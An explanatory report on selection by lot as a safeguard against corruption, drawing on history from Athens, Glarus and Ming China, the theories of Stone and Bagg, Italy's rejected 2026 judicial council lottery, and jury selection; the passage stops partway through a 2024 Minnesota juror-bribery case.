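# Selection by lot as a safeguard against corruption

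## How offices are bought, and where a lottery interferes

Sortition is the selection of public officials, jurors or committee members by lot instead of by election or appointment. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way. The republics of medieval Italy and several Swiss cantons used lots in their elections, imperial China used them to assign officials to posts, and common-law countries still use them to select jurors. Political theorists returned to sortition in the late 1980s, and most have since valued it for representation, because a chamber of citizens picked at random should look and think more like the public than a chamber of politicians. An older and narrower argument is that lots guard against corruption, because when no one chooses the official, a briber has no one to pay for the choice.

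Corruption here means using entrusted power for private gain, including in return for a bribe. Capture means an interested party's lasting influence over a body that ought to be independent of it. A boiler inspector who takes a bribe to pass a faulty boiler is corrupt. An inspectorate full of former boiler makers who expect to return to the trade may be captured even if none of them takes a bribe. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses both words more broadly, for the ways in which wealthy and powerful people bend public policy to their advantage. The distinction matters for lotteries because a draw can do a good deal to prevent capture but, by itself, rather little to prevent bribery.

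In this report, a briber is anyone who tries to influence a decision by payment, favour or threat. The pool is the set of people whose names go into the draw, and the panel is the group drawn from it.

### What earlier users wanted from the lot

Athens is the most famous case of selection by lot, but not a typical one. After the reforms of Cleisthenes in 508/507 BC, citizens chose the Council of 500, which ran the city's daily business, by lot for one-year terms. In *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, Demont (2010) counts several hundred other offices that Athenians filled by lot each year in the fourth century BC, along with a list of 6,000 jurors, while still electing their generals and some of their treasurers. He also shows that Greek aristocrats used lots long before democracy, and that Greeks often saw the result as a god's choice. He quotes the historian Mogens Hansen, who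 thought the Athenians used lots in their democracy to make sure nobody became captain of the ship of state.

The Italian republics used lots without any democratic aim. In the Lausanne conference collection *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe* (Chollet and Fontaine, 2017), Maud Harivel argues that Venice and Genoa used lots to hold their ruling circles together. She traces Venetian election techniques, including the mix of lots and votes that chose the doge, back to at least the thirteenth century. In medieval Florence, lots made competing business families take turns in government. English reformers later introduced lots into jury selection to keep powerful people from interfering with trials.

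Two cases are closer to what most people would call bribery. The Swiss canton of Glarus began drawing its officials by lot in 1640 because candidates were buying votes. In China, the Ming dynasty began assigning entry-level posts by lot in 1594 to limit the influence of factions and regional favouritism, and the succeeding Qing dynasty continued the practice until 1905.

The stated purpose of most modern citizens' assemblies is instead to represent the public. In Ireland, bodies made up wholly or mostly of citizens drawn by lot discussed same-sex marriage and abortion before the referendums of 2015 and 2018. Bagg would rather see such assemblies as a check on donors' and party leaders' hold over the political agenda.

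The people who set up these lotteries worried chiefly about factions and only sometimes about money. Chollet and Fontaine remark that the lot's power to make peace between rivals appears throughout the historical record, whereas its power against corruption is sometimes overestimated. A designer who wants to prevent corruption needs to know exactly where a briber can act.

### Three moments, and one licensing officer

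Suppose a city has one officer who licenses waste sites, and a haulage firm would make a fortune from a licence it does not deserve. The firm can act before the city selects the officer, between the selection and the licensing decision, or after the decision.

Before selection, the firm works on whoever does the selecting. If the mayor appoints the officer, it can donate to the mayor's campaign and put in a word for a friendly candidate; if voters elect the officer, it can pay for the friend's posters. Now let the city draw the officer from 200 qualified employees. There is no longer any appointment to lobby for. The firm might still cultivate people in advance, but ten friends in the pool give it a 5 per cent chance of a friendly officer, and even odds would take a hundred. The philosopher Peter Stone, on whom Bagg relies here, gives the general reason. Any procedure that lets good reasons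 influence a choice also lets in bad ones, and a draw excludes both. (The city pays for this by giving up the chance to pick its ablest candidate.)

That protection depends on a large pool. If the mayor first cuts the list to four names, and two of them are the firm's friends, the firm again has even odds of a friend being drawn, and it needs only two friends instead of a hundred. The firm's lobbying would then move to the shortlist.

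The draw does not protect the officer between selection and decision, because the firm can offer money or make threats as soon as it learns the officer's name. Bagg concedes this but replies that cash and violence are much easier to police than the subtler pressures on career officials. He adds that courts already protect jurors from both through anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial, and that a briber has little time to reach people who serve for only a few days. This is persuasive for a panel that sits for a week, but less so for an officer who holds the post for a year. Somebody serving a single short term may also have less to lose by taking a bribe than a career official, who puts a salary and a pension at risk.

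The firm could also tell the whole pool before the draw that it will pay 50,000 to whoever is selected, once it receives the licence. It then pays only if the bribe works, and a larger pool no longer lowers its odds. But a larger pool means more people who could report the offer. If each of the 200 independently has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent.

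A firm can reward a licensing officer after a decision without ever having mentioned a reward. It may be known for hiring former officers at twice their old pay, a practice called the revolving door. Or the officer may want a second term, and the mayor who grants it may listen to the firm. A lottery ends the hope of reappointment, since no favour improves anyone's chances in the next draw. The officer also owes the post to no patron. In *Bridging the Gap*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle make the related point that party leaders in parliaments cannot use committee seats to reward loyal members or punish rebels when the seats are assigned purely by lot.

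Bagg goes further and argues that ordinary people chosen by lot will not face career pressures of this kind. That seems right for a bus driver who spends a week on an oversight panel, but doubtful for the city's 200 qualified employees, because a waste company hires people like them and could still offer them jobs. A lottery also isn't needed to remove the lure of reappointment, since a mayor could do that just as well by appointing officers for a single nonrenewable term.

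Officials who share a background and a profession also tend to share blind spots, which may benefit the firm even if it bribes no one. Bagg counts this among the forms of capture that a draw from the general population can counter. A draw from the city's own staff would leave the problem largely unchanged.

### Glarus, or the price of an office

The Glarus experiment covers all of this except the licence. The canton's citizens elected their officials by show of hands at a yearly assembly, the Landsgemeinde, and candidates prepared for it with banquets, drink, gifts and promises. Aurèle Dupuis, in Chollet and Fontaine's collection, lists the earlier remedies that failed: a ban in 1540, a fine of 50 florins (100 for a repeat offence) in 1581, and then an oath by the winner that he had bought nothing. The rural cantons eventually put an official price on each office, with a third going to the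 voters and the rest to the treasury.

The Protestants of Glarus began using the lot in 1640 and the Catholics in 1649. According to the canton's account of the Landsgemeinde, Glarus had three assemblies between 1623 and 1837 because of the confessional split. For most posts, the Protestant assembly elected eight candidates, and a child handed each of them a ball wrapped in black. Seven balls were silver and one was gold, and the candidate who got the gold ball took the office. The Landammann, the highest magistrate, was not chosen by lot.

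A candidate who had bought his way onto the list of eight thus had only a one-in-eight chance of winning the office, which made votes worth less to him. This appears to have been the intention. A chronicle of 1714 mentions a rich citizen who had impoverished himself buying votes, and describes the reform as a way to restrain competition among the wealthiest. Hans Heinrich Elsiner, who proposed it, was the richest citizen in the canton. The lottery therefore protected the wealth of those who bought votes at least as much as it protected the public.

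Cheating moved to the draw itself, and in 1764 the assembly had to forbid candidates to swap balls. Johann Zwicky won the post of deputy to the Landammann five times running, from a shortlist that had three names in his day. If he was on the shortlist every time, his chance of winning five fair draws in a row was 1 in 243. A later cantonal archivist wrote drily of miraculous chances, though the run alone does not prove that Zwicky cheated.

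In 1791 the Protestant assembly went further and filled several offices by lot from all male citizens, whether or not they had put themselves forward. Nobody could buy a place on the shortlist any more, but winners still had to pay a fee to take office. When a peasant named Heinrich Ries drew the post of bailiff of Werdenberg, he faced a charge of around 5,500 florins, which Dupuis equates with 25,000 days' work at the average wage. He sold the post to a magistrate. Others did the same, and the families who had governed Glarus before the lottery continued to govern it. The canton had ended the buying of votes but still let winners sell their offices and keep all the money. Neighbouring Schwyz introduced lots in 1692 but had given them up by 1718, when its assembly put a bounty of a hundred ducats on anyone who promoted them again.

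### Choosing people, assigning work, choosing whom to inspect

Glarus used chance to decide who would hold power, which is sortition in the strict sense. Governments also use chance in two other ways, and an argument for one of these three uses does not necessarily apply to the others.

Random assignment matches existing officials to posts or cases. The clearest example is the Ming reform of 1594, when the Ministry of Personnel gave up its discretion over where to send candidates who had already qualified by examination. Clerks wrote the vacant posts on sticks and put the sticks into tubes, and the candidates drew. *Designing Heaven's Will* (Bó and Chen, 2021) reconstructs the procedure and its limits. A rule much older than the lottery barred officials from serving in their home province, where local families might gain control over them, and a candidate who drew such a post probably had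 to draw again. Critics complained that men with the best examination results landed in middling posts while better ones stood empty. Reports of tampering with the tubes soon followed, and the Qing later sealed the names and held the draws in public under the Censorate, the office that supervised other officials. Victorian Britain used a lottery to pick the judges for trials of electoral corruption.

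In the invented city, random assignment would mean keeping, say, five career officers and drawing lots to decide which of them handles each application. If the firm has bribed one of the five, it has a 20 per cent chance of being assigned to him. If it may withdraw an application and file it again, its chance of being assigned to him at least once in five attempts is 67 per cent, so the city also needs a rule that an application stays with the first officer who receives it.

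A random audit uses a lottery to choose which finished decisions an inspector will reopen, without changing how officers are chosen or cases are assigned. It raises the smallest bribe an officer will accept. If the city reopens one licence in ten, always detects a bribe when it does, and imposes a penalty that costs the officer 300,000, an officer who weighs only the money will want at least 30,000 to take the risk. Random audits are easily confused with the Athenian practice of having citizens drawn by lot audit certain magistrates as they left office, but that was sortition, because the lot chose the auditors.

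| What the city draws | Before selection | Between selection and decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer, from a wide pool (sortition) | The firm cannot arrange for its friend to get the post | The firm can bribe or threaten once it has the name | No reappointment to hope for; a job at the firm remains possible |
| The officer for each application (random assignment) | The firm can still place friends in the office, but each sees only a fifth of the applications | Same exposure once the officer is known | Promotion and outside jobs work as before |
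| The licences to reopen (random audit) | No change | Bribes remain possible and cost more | Favours become riskier if inspectors also look at later jobs |

Real institutions combine lotteries with elections. In the early decades of the French Third Republic, as Cirone and Van Coppenolle describe, the chamber used a lottery each year to sort all its deputies into eleven groups, and each group then elected three members of the powerful budget committee. A faction could still campaign for its candidates, but it could not know beforehand which groups it would have a majority in.

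## Deciding whether a lottery is worth its price

A city that draws its waste-licensing officer by lot can no longer choose the ablest candidate. Whether the protection against corruption is worth that loss depends on how often the city would otherwise appoint a less able candidate for improper reasons, and on how much better the ablest candidate would be than an ordinary one. Peter Stone built a theory of lotteries around this comparison.

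### Stone's argument

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone defines a lottery as a process whose particular result nobody can predict from the available information. His premise is that a procedure open to good reasons is also open to bad ones. This rests on how people ordinarily choose officials. A mayor who is free to appoint an officer because she knows the regulations is also free to appoint her because a haulage firm likes her, and he can always give her knowledge of the regulations as his reason. The city can tighten the criteria, but somebody still has to judge who meets them.

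A lottery keeps out good reasons as well as bad ones. Stone calls this its sanitizing effect, and concludes that a lottery should be used when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ablest of the city's 200 candidates would catch 90 of every 100 unlawful applications, an average one 75, and a friend of the firm only 40. If the mayor appoints the friend with probability q and the ablest candidate otherwise, the city can expect to catch 90 − 50q. A lottery would catch 75 on average, so it does better when q is above 15/50, or 30 per cent. The city should therefore use a lottery if its mayors sell half of their appointments, but not if they sell one in ten. Nobody can observe q directly, but a city can often judge the gap between the ablest candidate and the average one. The smaller that gap is, the less corruption it takes to justify a lottery.

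Not every advocate of sortition accepts the argument. *Short refutations of common arguments for sortition (part 4/4)* (2022), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, objects that people also have a reason for adopting an equal-chance lottery, which is that they regard everyone in the group as political equals. They also need reasons to set the size of the body, and a cleanly selected body can still make bad policy. All of this is true, but Stone needs only the weaker claim that the draw keeps reasons out of a single step, the picking of a name, even if a city has excellent reasons for holding it. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, by Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, warns against inferring that a process is unreasoned as a whole because one stage is. The objection is still a useful warning for designers, because whoever writes the rules of the draw acts on reasons, and some of them may be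 bad.

The same report separates strong uses of a lottery, which depend on reasons playing no part in the choice, from weak ones, which don't. A committee that rolls a die to save time is making a weak use of the lottery. Stone counts representative panels as a strong use, while Oliver Dowlen counts them as a weak one. Both count keeping bribers and patrons away from appointments as a strong use, and the rest of this section concentrates on it.

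In *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), Dowlen argues, mostly from history, that lots served chiefly to stop any person or faction from controlling appointments. In Bagg's summary of this account, the Athenians adopted lots because they made it hard for anyone to "systematically promote themselves or their followers". Dowlen interprets the lots of the late medieval Italian republics and of English juries in much the same way. A faction could accept such a system because it knew that its rivals could not pack the offices either. Bagg adds that the protection worked even though most of these lotteries drew from a small pool, so the officials hardly resembled the wider population.

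The case that lotteries were meant to curb faction is stronger for Italy than for Athens. Delannoi and his co-authors say only that this purpose "arguably" explains Athenian practice. A lottery that kept the peace among ruling families would not necessarily have stopped a haulage firm from bribing whichever family member drew the post.

### Bagg's three channels

Bagg applies Stone's argument to modern regulators and oversight bodies, and identifies three ways wealthy interests influence them: through the selection of officials, their career incentives, and their shared biases.

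A draw leaves nobody to lobby over who is selected, whether the usual method is appointment or election. Bagg argues that electing the members of every regulator would be impractical in any case. He also thinks lotteries are so simple and open that cheating is especially difficult, but the ball-swapping in Glarus suggests he is a little too optimistic.

Interested parties can still try to influence who is in the pool and what people in the pool believe. Landa and Pevnick point out in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that energy companies would have good reason to work on the public's view of climate change if members of the public might be drawn to legislate on it. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who favours legislatures chosen by lot, thinks this would achieve little, because advertising can make a candidate likeable but can hardly teach a future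 legislator how to vote on the details of a bill. Landa and Pevnick expect interest groups to adapt by promoting broad ideologies and rewarding the lottery winners who champion them. They may well be right about a national legislature, but a firm that wants one waste licence would have to persuade much of the city just to improve its odds in a single draw.

Bagg says that regulators may go easy on influential people to earn their good opinion, as well as for the jobs available through the revolving door. He admits that some career pressure is healthy, since it also holds professionals to their codes. Drawing people by lot from the general public weakens that pressure by selecting people whose careers lie elsewhere.

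That leaves cash, threats and rewards after the term ends. Stone concedes that the protection "does not last once the officials are identified and reachable". According to the Delannoi report, extending it requires that the people drawn take office immediately and that the authorities either sequester them or control and monitor who can reach them.

Bagg uses the legal scholar James Kwak's term "cultural capture" for the way social ties and professional habits tilt a regulator towards certain interests. Political insiders know more than the rest of the public, but Bagg cites research suggesting that their opinions are more central to their identity, so new information is less likely to change their minds. Ordinary people have fewer of these commitments, but they have prejudices of their own and need someone to explain the subject to them. Bagg thinks that racial prejudice, for instance, is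 less likely to distort a judgment about whether a company has captured an agency than a verdict in a criminal trial. He takes ordinary people's dependence on explainers much more seriously, and it is his main reason for opposing legislatures chosen by lot.

A draw among insiders blocks influence over selection just as well as a draw among the public, but it leaves the other two channels mostly open. A city can therefore draw from its own staff if it fears a corrupt mayor, but it has to draw from outside if it fears that its inspectors are too close to the people they inspect.

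### Competence, re-election and capture

Many people's first objection is that most citizens could not do most public jobs. Bagg's answer depends on the job. Legislators have to weigh many issues against one another, on an unlimited range of subjects, and he thinks even gifted people would need years of training to do this independently. He would therefore leave policymaking to elected and appointed officials. His proposed oversight juries would decide only whether a particular ruling favoured a private company, using criteria that the law sets in advance. That is a much narrower task, which people could learn in days. In terms of the licensing example, he looks for tasks that the average person can do almost as well as the ablest.

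Landa and Pevnick's objection to legislatures chosen by lot concerns incentives rather than competence. They distinguish between how much a person's decision affects the outcome, which they call pivotality, and how far that person has to answer for it. Elected representatives have plenty of power over outcomes, but voters can remove them. Members of a legislature chosen by lot would have that power without the threat of removal. They cite work by the political scientist Timothy Feddersen and colleagues, who found that people decide more selfishly when their choices matter more and nobody holds them to account.

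This is a serious argument against replacing a parliament with a lottery. It is weaker against a lottery for licensing officers, because the mayor, not the voters, reappoints them, and the haulage firm can buy the mayor's favour. Landa and Pevnick also concede that elections are an imprecise way to judge representatives, since each voter has one vote to cover years of decisions on many subjects.

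Landa and Pevnick also argue that capture might be worse under a lottery. Suppose a trade group becomes known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs. An elected legislator who wants another term can do only so much for the group before voters notice. A legislator chosen by lot will leave office whatever she does, and she will probably never have anything so valuable to sell again. Landa and Pevnick doubt that a sense of civic duty would hold her back, because one person's honesty can't keep the system honest. Heavy penalties might, but they would also deter cautious people from serving, so those who agreed would no longer resemble the public. The authorities could force people to serve, but Landa and Pevnick think this would restrict freedom too much.

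Newcomers would also depend on civil servants and lobbyists for their facts, and civil servants who disliked a decision could stall until the next group arrived. Short terms would therefore leave the permanent staff in charge, but long terms would give special interests time to buy the members. The body's power poses a similar dilemma, because special interests have more reason to capture a strong body, but a weak one can't do much about the corruption it was meant to cure.

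In the licensing example, suppose that one in five officers chosen by lot becomes corrupt, whereas the ablest candidate, if properly appointed, never would. Officers chosen by lot would then catch 68 in every hundred unlawful applications instead of 75. The city would do better with a lottery only if the mayor sold more than 44 per cent of appointments, up from 30 per cent.

Bagg accepts much of this as a case against legislatures chosen by lot, and cites Landa and Pevnick in support. He proposes keeping the task narrow and the service short, and having the opposing sides present the evidence themselves. Civil servants then have little control over what the members hear, and bribers have little time to reach the members. This deals fairly well with the dilemma about terms but less well with the one about power, because a panel that can block a merger worth billions is worth bribing even if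 it sits for only a week.

A review of Stone's book, published on Equality by Lot, proposes that assemblies chosen by lot should only vote, and by secret ballot. Someone trying to buy votes could then not check how a particular member had voted, but could still promise to pay every member if the decision went his way.

Neither side can settle the matter with data because there are no governments run by lot to study, and Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that their comparison is theoretical. They say a lottery is less exposed to corruption when the panel only advises, or when interest groups cannot tell in advance who will win or lose from a decision. A randomly selected citizens' assembly in British Columbia considered one such decision, the choice of voting system.

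### Everyone, or a vetted shortlist

A city can recover some of the lost competence by vetting candidates and then drawing from those who pass. In the licensing example, suppose honest vetting raises the average from 75 to 85. The draw is then better than appointment if the mayor sells more than one appointment in ten.

But vetting again gives the firm a shortlist to lobby over. If the vetters list four names and the firm gets one friend onto the list, the expected catch falls to just under 74, slightly worse than a draw from all 200 candidates. A shortlist therefore helps only if the people who write it are harder to corrupt than the mayor, or if they have no discretion. A rule that admits anyone with a certain licence and ten years' experience leaves a briber far less discretion to exploit than a committee that looks for "suitable" people. Even without vetting, volunteering can distort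 a pool, because a small and highly motivated group may put itself forward in disproportionate numbers, as Delannoi and colleagues note.

### Italy's judicial councils

Italy came close to writing both kinds of draw into its constitution. Its Superior Council of the Judiciary (CSM) appoints, promotes, transfers and disciplines judges and prosecutors, whom Italians call magistrates. The constitution gives these decisions to a council so that ministers don't make them. Magistrates elect two thirds of the council and Parliament elects one third, not counting ex officio members. Magistrates compete for their seats in organised factions called *correnti* ("currents").

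In 2019 a criminal investigation showed how the factions traded posts. Investigators in Perugia had put spyware on the phone of Luca Palamara, a prosecutor who had sat on the council and led the national magistrates' association. The phone recorded a late-night meeting at a Rome hotel where Palamara, several serving council members and two members of parliament discussed who should become Rome's next chief prosecutor. One of the politicians was a suspect in a case the Rome office was pursuing. Several council members resigned, and in 2020 the council expelled Palamara from the judiciary.

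In Stone's terms, the people who chose had been influenced by bad reasons. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and her justice minister, Carlo Nordio, proposed to exclude such reasons through a constitutional bill, *Norme in materia di ordinamento giurisdizionale e di istituzione della Corte disciplinare* (2025). The bill separated the careers of judges and prosecutors, gave each group its own council, and moved disciplinary cases to a new court. Zei (2026) writes in *La ratio del sorteggio* that the use of lots to fill all three bodies was among the most debated parts of the reform. De Carlo (2026), in *Il sorteggio dei componenti laici del CSM e dell'Alta Corte*, calls selection by lot almost entirely new to Italy, at least at the constitutional level.

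Under the new Article 104, reproduced in Rossi (2025), two thirds of each council's ordinary members would have been drawn by lot from the judges or the prosecutors. The remaining third would have been drawn from a list, elected by Parliament, of law professors and lawyers with at least fifteen years' practice. Cosulich (2026) calls the magistrates' lottery "plain" and the one for lay members "tempered". The new disciplinary court would have included nine magistrates (six judges and three prosecutors) drawn from those who met special requirements.

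The government said the lottery would rid the council of ideological factions and guarantee its impartiality, according to Ara's *First major setback for Meloni*. Supporters added that the council is an administrative body that manages careers, so it need not reflect magistrates' opinions. Cosulich observes that this argument fits poorly with the special treatment of the lay members. If the council only administers, Parliament has no more need than the magistrates do to choose its members for their views.

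Opponents argued that the reform would weaken judicial independence and give the government control over magistrates, which Meloni denied (Euronews, *Meloni admits defeat as Italians reject judicial reform in major referendum*, 2026). La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Separazione delle carriere, una riforma con alcuni punti critici* objected that politicians would still choose every name on the lay list, while magistrates would lose any chance to promote ideas or programmes through their candidates, since a magistrate chosen by lot would speak only for himself. *L'azzardo della riforma Nordio*, in the legal journal *Giustizia Insieme*, argues that the council's composition exists to serve its role as guarantor of judicial independence, and that a lottery breaks this connection. Others objected that a draw ignores merit.

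The plain lottery would have done part of what the government claimed. Faction leaders could no longer have picked the candidates, and the winners would not have owed them their seats. Faction members would still have sat on the council, roughly in proportion to their numbers, but in a draw of twenty judges, a faction with 30 per cent of the judiciary would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of a majority. Career pressure would have remained, because a judge who leaves the council still wants a good post. The members would also still have shared the outlook common to magistrates, since only magistrates were in the pool.

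The weak point was the lay list, because the new article did not say how many names Parliament had to put on it. A list barely longer than the number of seats would have left almost nothing to chance, so politicians could have gone on choosing members as a group while magistrates no longer could. It is harder to judge whether a council of unconnected individuals would also have been worse at resisting a minister, since factions can trade posts with politicians, as in 2019, but can also organise resistance to them.

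Both houses of Italy's parliament passed the same text of the bill twice, but without the two-thirds majorities that would have ruled out a referendum (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Italians voted on 22 and 23 March 2026 and rejected the reform by 53.75 to 46.25 per cent, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* (2026). Yes won only in the northern regions of Lombardy, Veneto and Friuli-Venezia Giulia. Turnout was 58.93 per cent, according to Interior Ministry figures in La Sicilia's *Justice Referendum* (2026), and the vote needed no quorum. Italy therefore still has a single council, and magistrates still elect their members of it.

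The result is little evidence of what Italians think of lotteries. Voters cast a single vote on the separated careers, the divided council, the disciplinary court and the draw, and the law's title mentioned the court but not the draw. Rainsford (2026) wrote in *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum* that the referendum had turned into a vote on Meloni's government.

### A checklist

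A lottery is more likely to be worth its price when:

- somebody can now buy or arrange the appointment, and has good reason to;
- an average member of the pool could do the job nearly as well as the best one, perhaps after a few days' preparation;
- the people who decide who goes into the pool have no stake in the result, or apply a fixed rule that leaves them no discretion;
- the work consists of judging particular cases against a standard that already exists;
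- those chosen serve briefly, and the authorities can control who approaches them.

It is less likely to be worth it when:

- appointments are mostly honest and the job rewards rare skill;
- a briber can simply wait and pay whoever wins the draw;
- voters watch the office closely and do remove people who abuse it;
- the winners would depend on permanent staff or lobbyists to understand their work;
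- a single non-renewable term or a ban on later jobs in the industry would remove the same temptation.

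## Deciding who is in the draw: juries

For centuries, when an English court needed jurors, it ordered the sheriff to summon them, and he chose the names. The Crown appointed most sheriffs, but the citizens of London elected theirs, and in the 1680s their choice came close to deciding treason cases. In July 1681 the government accused Stephen College, a joiner who campaigned against the king's Catholic brother, of treason. London's sheriffs were Whigs, members of the party that wanted to bar the brother from the throne, and the grand jury they chose refused to send College to trial. (A grand jury decides only whether there is a case to answer.) The Crown then took the case to Oxford, where a different sheriff chose the jurors, and College was hanged within weeks.

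That November another London grand jury refused to indict the Earl of Shaftesbury, the Whig leader. In 1682 the king's supporters got two Tories installed as sheriffs after a disputed election, and in 1683 juries chosen by Tory sheriffs convicted two prominent Whigs, Lord Russell and Algernon Sidney, who were both executed. Nobody had needed to bribe a juror, since the sheriffs could summon men who already agreed with them. Parliament listed "partial, corrupt and unqualified" jurors among its grievances in the Bill of Rights of 1689.

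In 1730 Parliament introduced a lottery to choose jurors for civil trials. The sheriff still supplied the names, normally between 48 and 72, but each name went on a separate slip of paper in a box, and someone with no interest in the case drew twelve in open court. A sheriff could still get twelve loyal jurors by summoning only loyal men. To block a verdict he needed just one friend on the jury, because verdicts had to be unanimous, and three friends among 48 names gave a 59 per cent chance that at least one would sit. The 1730 Act therefore also required parishes to post the names of qualified men on the church door, where neighbours could see who was missing.

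Political trials often did not use the lottery. In a prosecution for seditious libel, the Crown could ask for a "special jury" of wealthier men. A court officer chose 48 names, each side struck out twelve, and the jury came from the remaining 24. Jeremy Bentham attacked this system in *The Elements of the Art of Packing*, written in 1809 but not published until 1821. He complained that the same men served repeatedly for a guinea a trial. The defendant's twelve strikes gave little protection if the officer had filled all 48 places with such men. Robert Peel's Juries Act of 1825 replaced the officer's choice with a ballot.

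### The key men

American federal courts drew jurors by lot long before they had a fair way to choose who was in the draw. Until 1968, officials drew jurors' names in public from a box that had to contain at least 300. The clerk of the court and a jury commissioner, who had to belong to opposing political parties, took turns adding names to the box. This helped prevent one party from packing it, but did nothing about prejudices the two officials shared. In many districts they found names by asking "key men", such as employers, bankers and club officers, to recommend people of good character.

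When officials relied on "key men" to suggest names for a jury list, the list depended on whom those men knew. In *Rabinowitz v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court threw out a civil rights worker's perjury conviction in Georgia because of the way officials had compiled the jury list. Black people were about a third of the adult population there, but only about 6 per cent of the names on the list. Even a fair draw from that list could have produced nearly all-white juries.

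Congress ended the key-man system in federal courts with the Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968. The Act gives litigants a right to jurors "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community", and courts must start from voter lists instead of recommendations. States kept their own systems for longer. Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had volunteered in writing, and in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) the Supreme Court found that women made up 53 per cent of eligible people in the area but at most 10 per cent of those in the jury wheel. The volunteer rule kept most women out without any official having to exclude them, and volunteer pools cause similar problems in citizens' assemblies today.

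### From the voter list to the jury box

A federal criminal trial today combines several lotteries with several decisions by people who know whose names have come up.

1. Source lists (choice). The judges of each district adopt a written plan naming the lists they will use. They start from voter lists and must add others, such as driving-licence records, where voter lists alone would not give a fair cross-section. Nobody picks individuals, but people who appear on none of the lists have no chance of serving.
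2. Master wheel (chance). The clerk draws names at random from the lists, generally at least half of one per cent of the total, and must empty and refill the wheel at least every four years. The "wheel" is now usually a computer file.
3. Qualification (fixed rule). The clerk sends out a questionnaire, and the court removes anyone who is not an adult citizen, has lived in the district for less than a year, cannot manage in English, or has a serious criminal charge or conviction. Police officers, firefighters, soldiers on active duty and public officials are exempt. People who ignore the questionnaire also drop out unless the court pursues them.
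4. Summons (chance). The clerk draws again from the qualified names and sends a summons.
5. Excusals (choice). The court may excuse anyone for whom service would be an "undue hardship or extreme inconvenience". In a trial of six weeks, that can take out many carers and people who lose their wages.
6. Random call (chance). On the day of selection, the clerk calls people in random order from those who have turned up.
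7. Questioning and challenges for cause (choice). The judge, and often the lawyers, ask about jobs, relatives, opinions and links to the case. Either side can ask the judge to remove someone who cannot be impartial, and there is no limit on the number.
8. Peremptory challenges (choice). Each side can then remove a set number of people without giving a reason. In most felony trials the prosecution has six of these strikes, and the defendants together have ten.

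An error in compiling the jury pool can do as much harm as a dishonest sheriff. In 1992 a federal court in Connecticut found that residents of Hartford were missing from the pool for their own city because a computer program had read the final "d" of "Hartford" as a code for "deceased". New Britain was missing too, for a different reason, and about two thirds of the Black and Hispanic residents of that jury division lived in the two places. The error came to light because defendants challenged the makeup of the pool. The 1968 Act gives defendants a right to inspect the jury records. This right is worth copying in any lottery, because the people harmed by a bad list have the most reason to check it.

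The lawyers' strikes at the end of jury selection have a large effect on who serves. To be sure of twelve jurors after both sides have used every strike, a judge needs 28 people who remain after the challenges for cause, not counting alternates. The lawyers then remove 16 of them. If seven of the 28 belong to one ethnic group, a prosecutor can use six strikes to leave only one. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had struck all four Black people on the panel, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. But a lawyer can usually offer some other reason, which is the weakness Stone identified in appointments.

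Peremptory challenges can help prevent corruption. A prosecutor who suspects that a defendant knows someone on the panel, but cannot prove it, can remove that person anyway. Because each side can only remove people, neither can put a friend on the jury. Parliament nevertheless abolished the defence's peremptory challenges in England and Wales in 1988, and Arizona's Supreme Court abolished them in that state's courts from 2022. An institution that wants to keep peremptory challenges should probably allow each side only two or three, which is enough to remove a few people it suspects but not to reshape the panel.

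### Protecting twelve known people

Once the jurors have sworn their oath, the draw has done its work and courts have to rely on other protections.

The mildest protection is to keep the jurors' names from the public. In an anonymous jury, the judge withholds the names from the parties as well, usually after evidence that the defendant belongs to a group able and willing to interfere. Defence lawyers dislike this because it suggests to jurors that the defendant is dangerous and makes it harder to question the jurors. Anonymity also doesn't stop a juror from approaching the defendant's side. At the racketeering trial of the New York mafia boss John Gotti in 1986–87, the jury was anonymous, but a juror named George Pape sent word through a friend that he would sell his vote, and he got 60,000 dollars. The jury acquitted Gotti, and prosecutors learned of the deal only in 1991, when Gotti's deputy,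 Salvatore Gravano, began cooperating with them.

A judge can also sequester the jury, housing the jurors in a hotel under guard and controlling their calls and visitors. This prevents most attempts to approach them but is hard on jurors and expensive, so American judges tend to use it only during deliberations. Seating alternates is cheaper. A federal judge can seat up to six extra jurors, who hear all the evidence and step in if someone has to leave, so the trial can continue if a juror is found to have been bribed. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), a stranger had told a juror that he could profit from a favourable verdict. Since that decision, federal judges have had to hold a hearing when they learn of such contact.

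Secret deliberations protect jurors from pressure while they argue, but a briber can still tell how his juror voted if the jury acquits unanimously.

### The bag of cash in Minnesota

A fraud trial in Minneapolis in 2024 tested several of these protections. The case involved Feeding Our Future, a nonprofit at the centre of a scheme to claim federal money for children's meals that nobody had served. Seven defendants went on trial on 22 April, and prosecutors accused them of stealing 47 million dollars (MPR News, 2026). The court kept the jurors' names from the public, but the defendants had access to them.

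Shortly after jury selection, five people, three of them defendants, began targeting a woman the court called Juror 52. They researched her online, watched her home and tracked her movements, according to the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months' imprisonment for role in bribing a juror*. They chose her because she was the youngest juror and, they believed, the only one who was not white. FOX 9's *Feeding Our Future fraud* adds that the plot involved a GPS tracker and a written "blueprint" of arguments she could use on the other jurors. The group wanted an acquittal, and her vote alone could only have prevented a verdict, so she would have had to persuade the others.

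They also needed someone to make the offer, and hired Ladan Ali, a woman from Seattle, for 150,000 dollars. According to FOX 9's *Feeding our Future fraudster accused in juror bribery plot faces sentenced*, Ali worried that she would never see her fee, so she falsely told Abdimajid Nur, one of the defendants, that she had met the juror in a bar and that the juror would accept 500,000. Nur collected 200,000 as a first instalment and gave it to Ali in a car park. Abdulkarim Farah, the brother of two defendants, insisted on driving her to the house so that she could not run off with the money, but she still kept 80,000.

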